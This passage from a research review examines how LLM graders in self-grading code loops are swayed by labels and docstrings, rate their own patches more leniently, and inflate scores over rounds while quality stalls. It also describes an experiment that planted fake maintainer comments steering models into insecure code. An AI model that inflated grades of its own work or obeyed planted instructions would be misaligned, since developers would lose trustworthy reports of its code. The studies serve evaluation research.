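The GPT results are harder to interpret because, to save money, Zhao and colleagues ran these comparisons only with the right answer first. In that order, a grader that favours the first answer looks the same as one that judges well. The rise from 80.0% to 89.2% is consistent with bias but does not prove it without results from the swapped order. The drops in accuracy are better evidence that irrelevant notes affect verdicts. In the test-writing task, GPT's accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note said that the right answer came with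 "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

Labels affected accuracy most on hard problems. With the "refined revision" note, GPT's accuracy on code-writing problems rose only from 96.9% to 97.5% on easy ones, but from 60.2% to 75.0% on hard ones. When the note was attached to the wrong answer in the repair task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by only two points on easy problems but by 18 on hard ones, from 54.5% to 36.7%. A grader relies less on the label when it can find the bug itself. Bugs that survive several rounds of a loop are likely to be hard ones, where labels have the most influence.

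Zhao and colleagues also ran each comparison twice to see whether the grader would repeat its choice. Without any note, GPT did so for 85% of the code-writing pairs, 93% of the repair pairs and 70% of the test-writing pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so for 59%, 66% and 50%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

Adding a note often made the graders more consistent without making them more accurate, so repeating a grade is a poor check on whether it is right. A note about formatting and trivia raised GPT's consistency on test-writing from 70% to 82% but lowered its accuracy by 16 points. A confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on code-writing from 59% to 86% because the model picked the first answer almost every time.

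The figures for Qwen3-4B should be read with some caution, because it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases and the accuracy scores leave out the rest.

### How close these tests come to a self-grading loop

In both studies the researchers chose what to change, and no generator was optimizing for the grader's approval. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would discover these cues by itself, or how often. In a real loop, a model might find weaker cues, or stronger ones that nobody has thought to test.

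Moon and colleagues added boasts, false descriptions and random letters to code, which are poor imitations of good style. Revision in a loop tends to add docstrings, explanatory comments and descriptive names instead. They showed that text with no bearing on behaviour can change a verdict, which is the assumption behind drift. They did not measure how much credit a grader gives for a well-written docstring, and it could be more or less than for the words "correct code". Some cues are also easy to remove, since a developer can strip out comments before grading.

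The graders in these studies had not written the code they judged. Moon and colleagues used programs by human contestants, and Zhao and colleagues used answers from an existing benchmark, so neither study can show whether a model is more easily misled when the bug comes from its own misunderstanding of the task. The graders in both studies also made a single decision, whereas a self-grading loop often produces a score and written advice. A comment in the code might raise a score from 6 to 7 without changing the verdict, or change the advice without changing the score.

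### Graders of late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are now out of date, and newer ones wrongly accept far fewer short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to judge 1,036 Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the wrong programs and rejected 10.6% of those labeled right. Many of the rejected programs did have bugs, which the benchmark's tests had missed. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models rejected 3.7% of the right programs.

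With these rates, a grader that sees 60 right and 40 wrong programs would accept 58.2, and 99.3% of those would be right. For GPT-4o, 77.5% of the accepted programs were right. Some of the difference comes from the programs, since Farrag's came from well-known benchmarks and most of their bugs were planted. A fairer comparison is with an earlier study by Jin and Chen, whose programs and prompts Farrag reused. Under the original scoring, the older models accepted 11.5% of the wrong programs and the newer ones accepted 6.8%. The benchmark labels some working programs as wrong, which inflates both percentages.

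*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar pattern in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of correct and incorrect designs without simulating them. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs but rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Most of these bugs came from language models. On 42 designs that had both a model-written bug and an artificial one, graders missed 5.6% of the model-written bugs and 1.8% of the artificial ones. Mahmud suggests this is because an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's bug sits in code "generated to look right". If so, tests with artificial bugs make graders look safer than they would be in a self-grading loop.

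Two studies show that verdicts on an unchanged program depend on how the developer asks. In Farrag's study, asking for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict raised the false rejection rate from 10.6% to 16.0%. In Mahmud's, three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 points more accurate when they had to trace the circuit's logic and give their reasons before the verdict instead of after it. Neither study changed the surface of the code, and Mahmud removed comments that hinted at the answer.

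An overly strict grader does harm in a loop, because the model then edits code that already works. When Farrag's graders rejected programs that later checks had not shown to be faulty, 35 of the 121 fixes they proposed failed the tests or did not run.

The 1.0% figure also leaves out the hardest bugs. Farrag found faults in 79 programs that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted as right. Removing these programs lowered the false rejection rate from 10.6% to 3.7%, which implies that the graders had approved them about 60% of the time. The approval rate is still about half without the 29 programs that fail only at numeric limits, such as integers too large for the computer to store. The true approval rate for programs with such hidden faults may be higher, because Farrag looked mainly at programs that at least one grader had rejected.

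A comment like "correct code" could matter more today for faults that graders already often miss. For GPT-4o, the comment multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong Python program by about 1.6. If it had the same effect on a current grader, the false acceptance rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.6% for planted bugs, and from about 60% to 71% for faults like those in the 79 programs.

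## Whether models favour code they wrote themselves

Most of the graders described so far judged code they had not written. In a self-grading loop, the grader judges its own code, and the fourth step of the argument for drift depends on the assumption that a grader is more likely to miss errors in code it wrote.

Suppose a model compares two versions of a `median` function. Its own has a docstring but is faulty, while another model's is correct but has no docstring. If the model picks its own, it may have misread the task both when writing the function and when judging it. It may favour code with docstrings, whoever wrote it. It may favour the function because it recognises it as its own work. Or it may be more lenient because the function appears in the conversation as its own earlier reply.

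*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to choose its own output over another's, for whatever reason. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to identify its own output. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same output higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A model can show any of these without the others. Studies of code have found that models often choose their own faulty programs, can hardly recognise their own code, and grade code more leniently when it appears in their own earlier reply.

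### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

A model that writes better programs should choose its own more often, so a high rate of choosing them does not by itself show bias. Chen and colleagues ran the programs to separate merit from bias. Their eleven judges, all open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, compared their own solutions with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, on short Python tasks from MBPP+, a benchmark with extra tests. The judges saw each pair in both orders, without author names, and could declare a tie. If a judge switched programs when the order changed, the researchers also counted that as a tie.

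The definitions use only tasks on which exactly one of the two programs is correct. Self-preference is *legitimate* when the judge chooses its own program and that program is the correct one. It is *harmful* when the judge chooses its own and the other one is correct. Chen and colleagues turn these into two rates:

$$\text{legitimate} = \frac{\text{chose own, own correct}}{\text{chose own}}, \qquad \text{harmful} = \frac{\text{chose own, other correct}}{\text{other correct}}$$

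The legitimate and harmful rates have different denominators, so a judge can have a high legitimate rate and still choose its own program most of the time when that program is wrong. Suppose that on 30 such tasks the judge's own program is correct 20 times and the other model's 10 times. The judge chooses its own program in 18 of the 20 cases and in 6 of the 10. Its legitimate rate is 18/24, or 75%, where 24 is the number of times it chose its own program. Its harmful rate is 6/10, or 60%, where 10 is the number of times its own program was wrong.

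The legitimate rate also rises with writing skill, even if the judge always chooses its own program. Such a judge would score 20/30, or 67%, in this example, and 90% if it had written the correct program in 27 of the 30 cases. The rate therefore depends heavily on the opponent. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own program over one by the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, its own was the correct one 98% of the time, compared with 40% against GPT-4o. For Llama-3.3-70B, the two figures were 100% and 31%. A high average over mostly weaker opponents is weak evidence about a loop, where the competing drafts come from the same model.

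The harmful rate is more relevant because it covers cases where there is a bug to find. Averaged over the seven opponents, it ranged from 40% for Gemma-2-27B to 68% for Llama-3.1-70B. On mathematics and factual questions, models that solved more tasks also had clearly higher harmful rates. This pattern was weak on code, where Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 44%, well below that of Llama-3.1-70B, its predecessor of the same size. Some of these averages rest on very few cases. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's harmful rate against the smallest Llama was 16.7%, consistent with one case in six.

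All these judges had to answer immediately with a single letter, and the earlier correlation of 0.90 between writing and judging skill comes from the same verdicts. Chen and colleagues then let some of the judges reason before answering, and the harmful rate fell sharply. The table shows the harmful rate in per cent.

| Judge | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 | 21.1 | 12.9 |
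| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.6 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

The first two columns compare the same model with and without reasoning, but the judges in the third are different models, built on similar foundations and trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They also judged programs they had written themselves, so the bugs differ. The drop in that column therefore combines the effects of longer reasoning, different training and different code. A judge can also lower its harmful rate by declaring more ties, without finding the correct program any more often. Still, the direction of the change is the same for all five pairs of models, and models that reason before they answer are now common.

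### Missing a bug without favouring its author

A model that failed a task may be bad at judging wrong programs for that task, no matter who wrote them. To show that authorship matters, an experiment would have to compare how often a judge accepts its own wrong programs with how often it accepts other models' wrong programs. The harmful rate does not measure this difference.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images rather than code. It measured how much more readily models accepted their own answers than other models' answers, separately for right and wrong answers. On average the gap was larger for wrong answers, so the models' leniency towards their own mistakes went beyond a general preference for their own output.

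A model could show even this pattern without recognising the answer as its own, because the shared blind spots described earlier would produce it too. The bug gets through either way, but hiding the author's identity would help only if recognition were the cause.

A developer also can't count on a stronger model to be more impartial. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored every answer out of ten, and the comparisons used only pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. The researchers measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs, minus a baseline from comparisons that excluded its answers. Greater ability often had no correlation with lower bias, and sometimes went with higher bias.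 This result depends on whether the paired answers were equally good. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic ones on about 80% of pairs.

### Models hardly recognise their own code

If a model could recognise its own code, it could favour that code even in a fresh context with no names attached. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether five commercial models could recognise their own code: DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, a model saw a single program and had to say whether the program was its own. A third of the programs were, so a model that always answered "no" would be right two-thirds of the time. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on its own programs and its accuracy on the others.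 Guessing and always giving the same answer both score 50%.

Across five models and three sets of programming tasks, balanced accuracy at recognising their own code ranged from 49% to 58%. The models differed in how often they claimed code as their own. GPT-5 claimed none of 1,668 programs, while Grok and Gemini claimed between 58% and 97%, largely regardless of who had written them.

Models seemed much better at recognising their own code when they saw two programs for the same task and had to pick theirs. GPT-5 picked correctly 82% of the time against Grok, and Claude Haiku 84% of the time against DeepSeek. But Claude Haiku picked correctly only 32% of the time against GPT-5, well below chance. Program length explains most of these results, as the following selection of the 14 pairings shows.

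| Model asked | Other author | Own program is the longer one | Picks its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2% | 41% |

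Over all 14 pairings, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.93. Most models claimed the longer and better documented program as their own. Of the four models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested in every combination, DeepSeek wrote the shortest code, and it regularly claimed the other model's program. GPT-5 seems to have followed documentation more than length. Against Claude Haiku and Gemini, which also document their code, it picked the longer program only about half the time and recognised its own code no better than chance.

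Barkhordar and Thapa built a simple statistical classifier from short sequences of characters, and it told Claude Haiku's code from DeepSeek's 99% of the time. The code therefore differs in detectable ways, but the models could not use those differences when simply asked to identify it. Training may help, as Barkhordar and Thapa cite a study by Gardner-Challis and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to recognise another model's code could do so even without comments. Stronger models might also do better on longer code, since Barkhordar and Thapa tested mainly small or fast models and programs averaging 7 to 20 lines.

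### A preference for documentation

Barkhordar and Thapa also tested whether models prefer their own code without being told which code is theirs. The judge had to say which of two programs was better, putting correctness first and ignoring comments, docstrings and formatting unless they affected correctness. The two models that wrote the programs each judged the pair, and so did a third model that had written neither. If a model chooses its own code more often than the third model chooses that same code, that suggests self-preference.

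The study found that only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own code. It chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, the neutral judge, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time, a difference of 11.8 percentage points. DeepSeek also preferred Claude's program to its own, choosing it 64.2% of the time, close to the neutral judge's rate. GPT-5 showed no sign of favouring itself against DeepSeek, since both it and the neutral judge chose GPT-5's program 71% of the time.

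Claude Haiku's preference for its own code was largely a preference for documentation. When only one of the two programs had a docstring, Claude picked that program 84% of the time. When it judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's, having written neither, it still picked the documented program 76% of the time. Claude writes docstrings in 98% of its solutions to these tasks and DeepSeek in 26%, so a judge that prefers docstrings will usually choose Claude's code over DeepSeek's. Against Gemini, which also documents its code, Claude did not favour its own programs.

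The judges evidently didn't follow the instruction to disregard docstrings. All three preferred Claude's programs, although DeepSeek's were correct slightly more often (72.8% compared with 69.6%). But on 228 of the 254 tasks both programs passed or both failed, so the judges had to choose on grounds other than correctness, and their preference doesn't quite show that style outweighed it.

To check the explanation, Barkhordar and Thapa used a script to delete comments, docstrings and type hints (notes that declare what kind of value a variable holds), rename local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and standardise the layout. The same share of programs passed the tests as before. Both versions of `median` from the opening example would still be wrong after these changes, and they would look almost identical, apart from the extra variable in the second.

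On the stripped code, Claude Haiku chose its own program 47.8% of the time and the neutral judge chose it 48.9% of the time. The self-preference had disappeared, along with most of the apparent self-recognition. GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell from 82% to 45%. The classifier could still tell GPT-5's stripped code from that of the other models at least 93% of the time, so the code still contained some evidence of who wrote it, but the models were not using it.

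The experiment removed every surface feature at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of docstrings from the effect of names. Stripping also made 72 of the Claude and DeepSeek pairs identical, and the remaining 184 could be too few to reveal a small remaining preference.

For a self-grading loop, this is close to the worry described at the start. A model that favours documented code and also writes it will rate its own style highly, even without recognising the code as its own. It would rate another model's docstrings just as highly.

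### Grading in the conversation that produced the code

So far the judge has seen its own code as an anonymous program. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied what happens when the code appears as the model's own earlier work. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects on GitHub, each with tests that show whether a proposed change, or *patch*, solves the problem. A model rated each patch for correctness out of ten, in one of three formats:

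- In the *same-turn* format, one request asks the model to write a patch and rate it, and both appear in a single reply.
- In the *previous-turn* format, the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the baseline format, the user pastes the patch into a fresh context as a proposed solution, without naming an author.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half:

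$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

Random ratings have an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ones have an AUROC of 1. The baseline format scored 0.99, the previous-turn format 0.92 and the same-turn format 0.89. With 60 right patches and 40 wrong ones, there are 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong patch. The ratings put about 24 of those pairs in the wrong order in the baseline format, 192 in the previous-turn format and 264 in the same-turn format.

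AUROC does not change if a grader adds a point to every rating, so ordinary leniency cannot explain the fall. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones. This is a worse fault than the one Moon and colleagues found, in which the comment "correct code" mainly made graders more lenient across the board. A developer can correct for general leniency by requiring a higher rating, but no threshold will fully separate good patches from bad once their ratings overlap.

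*Self-Attribution Bias* is inconsistent about which model rated which patches. In its main account of the result, models rate their own patches in every format, so only the conversation would change. In the figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code, so the grader changes too. A later passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader and gives its score on another model's patches as 0.99. The blog post of the same title also describes the drop of 0.10 as the difference between rating another model's patches and rating one's own. The drop may therefore reflect a change of format, grader or author.

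A larger comparison, in which models rated one another's patches as well as their own, provides firmer evidence. Moving a patch from a fresh context into the grader's own earlier reply raised its rating most when the grader had actually written it. The effect was much smaller for other models' patches, and often absent. The previous-turn request was worded the same way for every model's code, so its wording can't fully explain the higher ratings.

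In the discussion below the blog post, Khullar's team reported that when models rated patches in a fresh context with no cue about authorship, they were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards those of others. This fits what Barkhordar and Thapa found with anonymous programs. However, a commenter there reasonably questioned the ratings, because almost all the other models seemed to give GPT-5's patches lower marks than those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano. That is hard to reconcile with graders that put 99% of pairs in the right order.

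Khullar and colleagues also tested approval of insecure code. They planted fake maintainer comments in the project files, with instructions to use dangerous practices such as running unchecked shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked whether each patch should go into the project. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as their own work.

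Telling graders who wrote the code had almost no effect on their ratings in a study by Khullar and colleagues. Graders saw identical insecure patches in a fresh context, with a note that the grader had written the patch, a note that another model had, or no note. Each grader's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Naming a specific model as the author can matter more. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, one reviewing model changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging code to testing it first when the label named one of Google's Gemma models. OpenAI's gpt-oss favoured names from its own family, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B ranked its own family last when the prompts were in English. These preferences seem to depend on the brand and don't reliably favour the reviewer's own family.

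Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated insecure code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

It is unclear why the conversation matters. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's reluctance to abandon a course of action they have chosen, and suggest that training models to behave coherently may contribute. A commenter on the blog post wondered whether the cause was the process that led up to the code or just seeing the code twice. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

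### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

A loop also needs the model to accept changes to what it wrote. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on text. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or including a certain word. The official checker selected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, an edit that fixed the fault without breaking anything else, so no model judged the edits.

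The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model made the same decision in a fresh context. Over 85 drafts by four mid-sized models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the models with a fresh context rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). It would have been positive if models were reluctant to accept corrections to their own drafts.

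In an earlier pilot, Guey and Bougault only told two models that a draft was the model's own or another model's. The models accepted 44.3% of the good edits when told the draft was their own and 43.5% when told it was another model's. Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model who wrote something has very little effect.

The main comparison could hide a real bias because the fresh judge always came from a different model family, and the families differed greatly in strictness. Models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits to their own drafts, but fresh judges rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. For example, a model might reject 10% of such edits in a fresh context and 15% as the author. If the outside judge rejects 20%, the author seems more willing to accept edits, even though authorship has made it less willing.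 A cleaner test would use the same model in both roles, as Khullar and colleagues did in their comparison of formats.

When authors did reject a good edit, they cited a flaw in it, such as a spoiled rhyme in a limerick, in 38 of their 39 stated reasons. The other was a preference for the original. However, these counts rely on GPT-4o mini's sorting of the reasons, and a stated reason may not be the real cause of a decision.

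### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies differ in what the model judges, in how its own work appears, and in what they compare its verdict with.

| Study | What the model does | How its own work appears | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chooses between two short programs | Anonymous | Test results |
| Barkhordar and Thapa | Chooses between two short programs | Anonymous | A neutral model's choice |
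| Khullar and colleagues | Rates a patch or decides on approval | As its own earlier reply | The same patch in a fresh context |
| Guey and Bougault | Accepts or rejects an edit to a text | As its own earlier reply | Another model in a fresh context |

Chen and colleagues found that judges often chose their own faulty programs, while Barkhordar and Thapa found self-preference in only one pairing. The studies' different definitions of bias can explain much of this difference. A judge that misses a bug in its own program counts as biased in the first study, but in the second it counts only if a neutral judge would have chosen differently. However, the second study had few tasks where a judge could wrongly prefer faulty code. Only 26 of the 254 tasks that Claude Haiku and DeepSeek shared had one correct and one faulty program. It is therefore still unclear whether models favour their own faulty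 code over correct code more than an equally skilled neutral judge would.

The two findings on reasoning are also compatible. Chen and colleagues compared immediate verdicts with reasoned ones on anonymous code. The difficulty there is finding the bug, and reasoning helps with that. Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning time of a model whose conversation presented the code as its own work. If the conversation causes the leniency, more reasoning within it may not remove the leniency.

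The results of Khullar and colleagues and of Guey and Bougault are the hardest to reconcile, since in both studies the model judges its own work in the conversation that produced it. The results may differ because the studies used different judges, or because they set different tasks. Guey and Bougault's models saw a specific repair and could easily check whether a text was now in capitals. A model rating a patch has to find the fault by itself, in code whose behaviour is hard to predict. Bias has more effect when the evidence is unclear, just as labels in the grader's instructions swayed verdicts most on hard problems. If the task explains the difference, a model that grades its own code would readily accept a correction once something else has pointed to the bug, and would have most trouble noticing the bug unaided. No experiment has yet tested this on code that the same model wrote and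 graded.

In a pure self-grading loop, the model writes every draft, so it never chooses between its own code and code from another source. Self-preference in the strict sense therefore matters less for the loop than inflated ratings or mistaken approvals, which Khullar and colleagues measured. A fresh context should remove most of the leniency that comes from the conversation, but it does not remove a preference for docstrings. Neither a fresh context nor stripped code helps with a bug that the model cannot detect.

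Khullar and colleagues had models rate a patch soon after it appeared in the conversation and did not study long exchanges. In a loop, each round adds another complaint and another attempt to the conversation. This could strengthen the leniency, or weaken it if the complaints keep the model's attention on the faults.

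## What happens to scores and quality over repeated rounds

The experiments on graders and authorship judged each program only once or a few times, so they could not show drift over repeated rounds. A 2024 experiment on essays established the effect. Later studies of code usually lack either a grade from the model or tests of the programs between rounds.

### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave it an overall score and suggested changes. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. GPT-3.5 filled both roles in one half of the experiment and GPT-4 in the other, and both models are now several generations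 old.

The judge and the author could each see either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 chains for each model. Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to apply the same scoring guide. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same chain. A copy of the judge also scored the essays one at a time, without seeing the conversation or influencing the revisions.

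With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones. In the last round the human scores fell, while the judge's levelled off.

The scores from the copy that read one essay at a time stayed close to the human raters' scores. This counts against the hypothesis of Pan and colleagues that author and judge share the same blind spots, because the copy had the same weights as the author and should have shared them. The copy differed only in not seeing the conversation, so the result fits the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues later measured in code. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no run used different models as author and judge.

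The results from the four settings also suggest that the conversation contributes to the gap between the judge's scores and human scores. When judge and author saw the same number of previous rounds, the judge's scores were clearly higher than the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because a pair that saw one and three rounds had more to read than a pair that saw one each, yet only the second pair showed a clear gap. But it is hard to see why a judge would become more accurate because the author sees a different amount of history. With 23 essays per setting, the gaps may also be similar in size even if one is significant and another is not.

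The scores for separate qualities are more relevant to the concern about code. For GPT-3.5, human scores kept rising along with the judge's only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), which are an essay's closest equivalent to naming and layout in code. On depth, details and style, the human raters saw no further improvement after the first round, or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds.

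GPT-4 did better. It still gave higher scores than the human graders did, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end. A developer relying on GPT-4's grades would have correctly concluded that the essays improved but misjudged by how much.

### Translation, constrained writing and mathematics

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran loops of up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They measured *self-bias*, the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

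$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{self-score}_i - \text{true score}_i\right)$$

In the translation task, a perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum of −25. Paying people to score every version would have cost too much, so Xu and colleagues mostly estimated the true score with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation.

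The models translated from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, and their self-bias grew over the rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their revisions higher and higher scores, but the translations did not improve on BLEURT, an automatic measure. A graduate student also scored a sample of 50 Yoruba translations by hand. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 points before the first round to 14.6 after the tenth, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. These figures rest on one person's judgement, but they agree with the BLEURT results.

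One of GPT-4's translations went wrong in much the same way as the `median` function. The Yoruba sentence is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as healthy rats developing diabetes, which reverses the meaning. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but left the meaning reversed. The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, where 0 means a perfect translation.

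Xu and colleagues also found that an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding rose over the rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, even though the translations were no more accurate. In another test, the three models paraphrased 100 translations from a separate system, with instructions to restyle the sentences without improving them. The quality fell, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements.

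The writing task required a text containing all of about 30 given words. Repeated rounds helped GPT-3.5, which included every word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its texts by the fifth round, after which it stopped improving. But its estimate of its success rose much faster than its actual success. This gap, called self-bias, also grew on 100 mathematics problems.

Some of this growth comes from the design of the loop. A revision replaced the earlier version only if the model gave it a higher score, so the self-score could never fall. Like best-of-*n* selection, this rule partly favors outputs whose scores are too high by chance, so even purely random scoring errors would raise self-bias. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any revision. When the small model LLaMA2-7B chose the best of its own translations, its self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate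 to 20.9 with 32. Growing self-bias therefore doesn't prove that a model favors its own work more with each round. Either way, the developer sees higher grades without better translations.

The loop also showed the model only the latest version and the latest feedback, so grades can diverge from quality even without a long shared conversation. Starting each round in a fresh context may remove the inflation that Pan and colleagues saw, but keeping only higher-scoring drafts would still create some. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with error reports from a program that had access to the reference translation, the translations did improve over five rounds, so the models could repair faults that the program had located.

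### One model revising code, with hidden tests

Kadam reran Self-Refine on current models and measured the results with hidden tests. Each technique could call the model four times per task. Self-Refine uses one call for the first draft and two for each round, one for the criticism and one for the revision, so four calls allow only one complete round. The table compares a single attempt with the result of Self-Refine. The first two measures are pass rates in per cent, and the third is a readability score from 1 to 5 that Claude Opus 5.5 gave to programs from a different set of tasks.

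| Model | HumanEval+, single | HumanEval+, loop | New contests, single | New contests, loop | Readability, single | Readability, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4 | 89.5 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 4.30 | 4.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 | 81.6 | 21.9 | 24.1 | 3.55 | 3.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 | 85.0 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 3.74 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2 | 91.3 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 3.96 | 4.01 |

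Gemma 4 31B comes closest to the feared pattern of scores rising while quality falls. Its readability score rose by almost half a point, while its pass rate on HumanEval+ fell by 11 percentage points. The two measures come from different tasks, so they do not show that the same programs became more readable but less correct. The readability judge was also outside the loop, so its scores did not guide the revisions.

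The drop on HumanEval+ is well outside the margin of error for both Gemma 4 31B and Opus 5.5. If the loop's first drafts were as good as the single attempts, the loop must have broken at least 7% of Opus 5.5's working programs and at least 11% of Gemma 4 31B's. If it also repaired any faulty programs, it must have broken more than that.

These two models also had the highest starting scores, about 96%, so they had many working programs to damage and few faulty ones to repair. They may also have memorised HumanEval solutions, in which case any revision would tend to move them away from a right answer. Kadam considers both explanations possible. Scores on the new contests, held after the models were trained, showed no clear change, but the margin of error is about six points, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed.

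Self-Refine raised Gemma 4 31B's pass rate on LiveCodeBench, another collection of contest problems, from 69.9% to 78.9%, a gain beyond the margin of error. The same model lost eleven points on a different benchmark when running the same loop.

Kadam also tested thirteen models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks in full software projects. In this test, a coding agent criticised its own work between complete attempts. Opus 5.5's pass rate fell from 75.2% to 68.5%, just beyond the margin of error, and no other model's pass rate clearly changed.

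Even the improvement in style was due in large part to the extra calls. After Self-Refine, analysis tools found 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than in a single attempt. Sampling four programs and keeping the one with the fewest flagged issues left 4.2 to 5.4 fewer issues than Self-Refine did. This comparison somewhat favours sampling, because the tools that picked the programs overlap with those that counted the issues. But the readability judge, which the sampling method did not use, also preferred the sampled programs for three of the four models. Self-Refine still did not beat sampling on maintainability with eight or sixteen calls, which allowed three and seven complete rounds respectively.

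There is little other evidence of this kind. Only 17 of the studies in Kadam's review were about self-refinement for readability, speed or security, and 10 of those also measured correctness.

### Security after repeated "improvements"

Two studies followed code through ten rounds of revision and counted security vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit. In their main experiments the model gave no grade, so there was no grade to hack. The studies show that code degrades under repeated rewriting, which is also how working programs break, but they are not evidence of reward hacking.

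In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs that analysis tools and expert reviewers had cleared of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times for each of four kinds of request, producing 400 programs in all. The requests were to make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. After each round, they checked the code with analysis tools and by hand.

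The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to improve the code to 67 and requests for security to 38. The vague requests most resemble a self-grading loop. When GPT-4o tried to make code more secure, it succeeded in 27% of the rounds, mostly among the first three.

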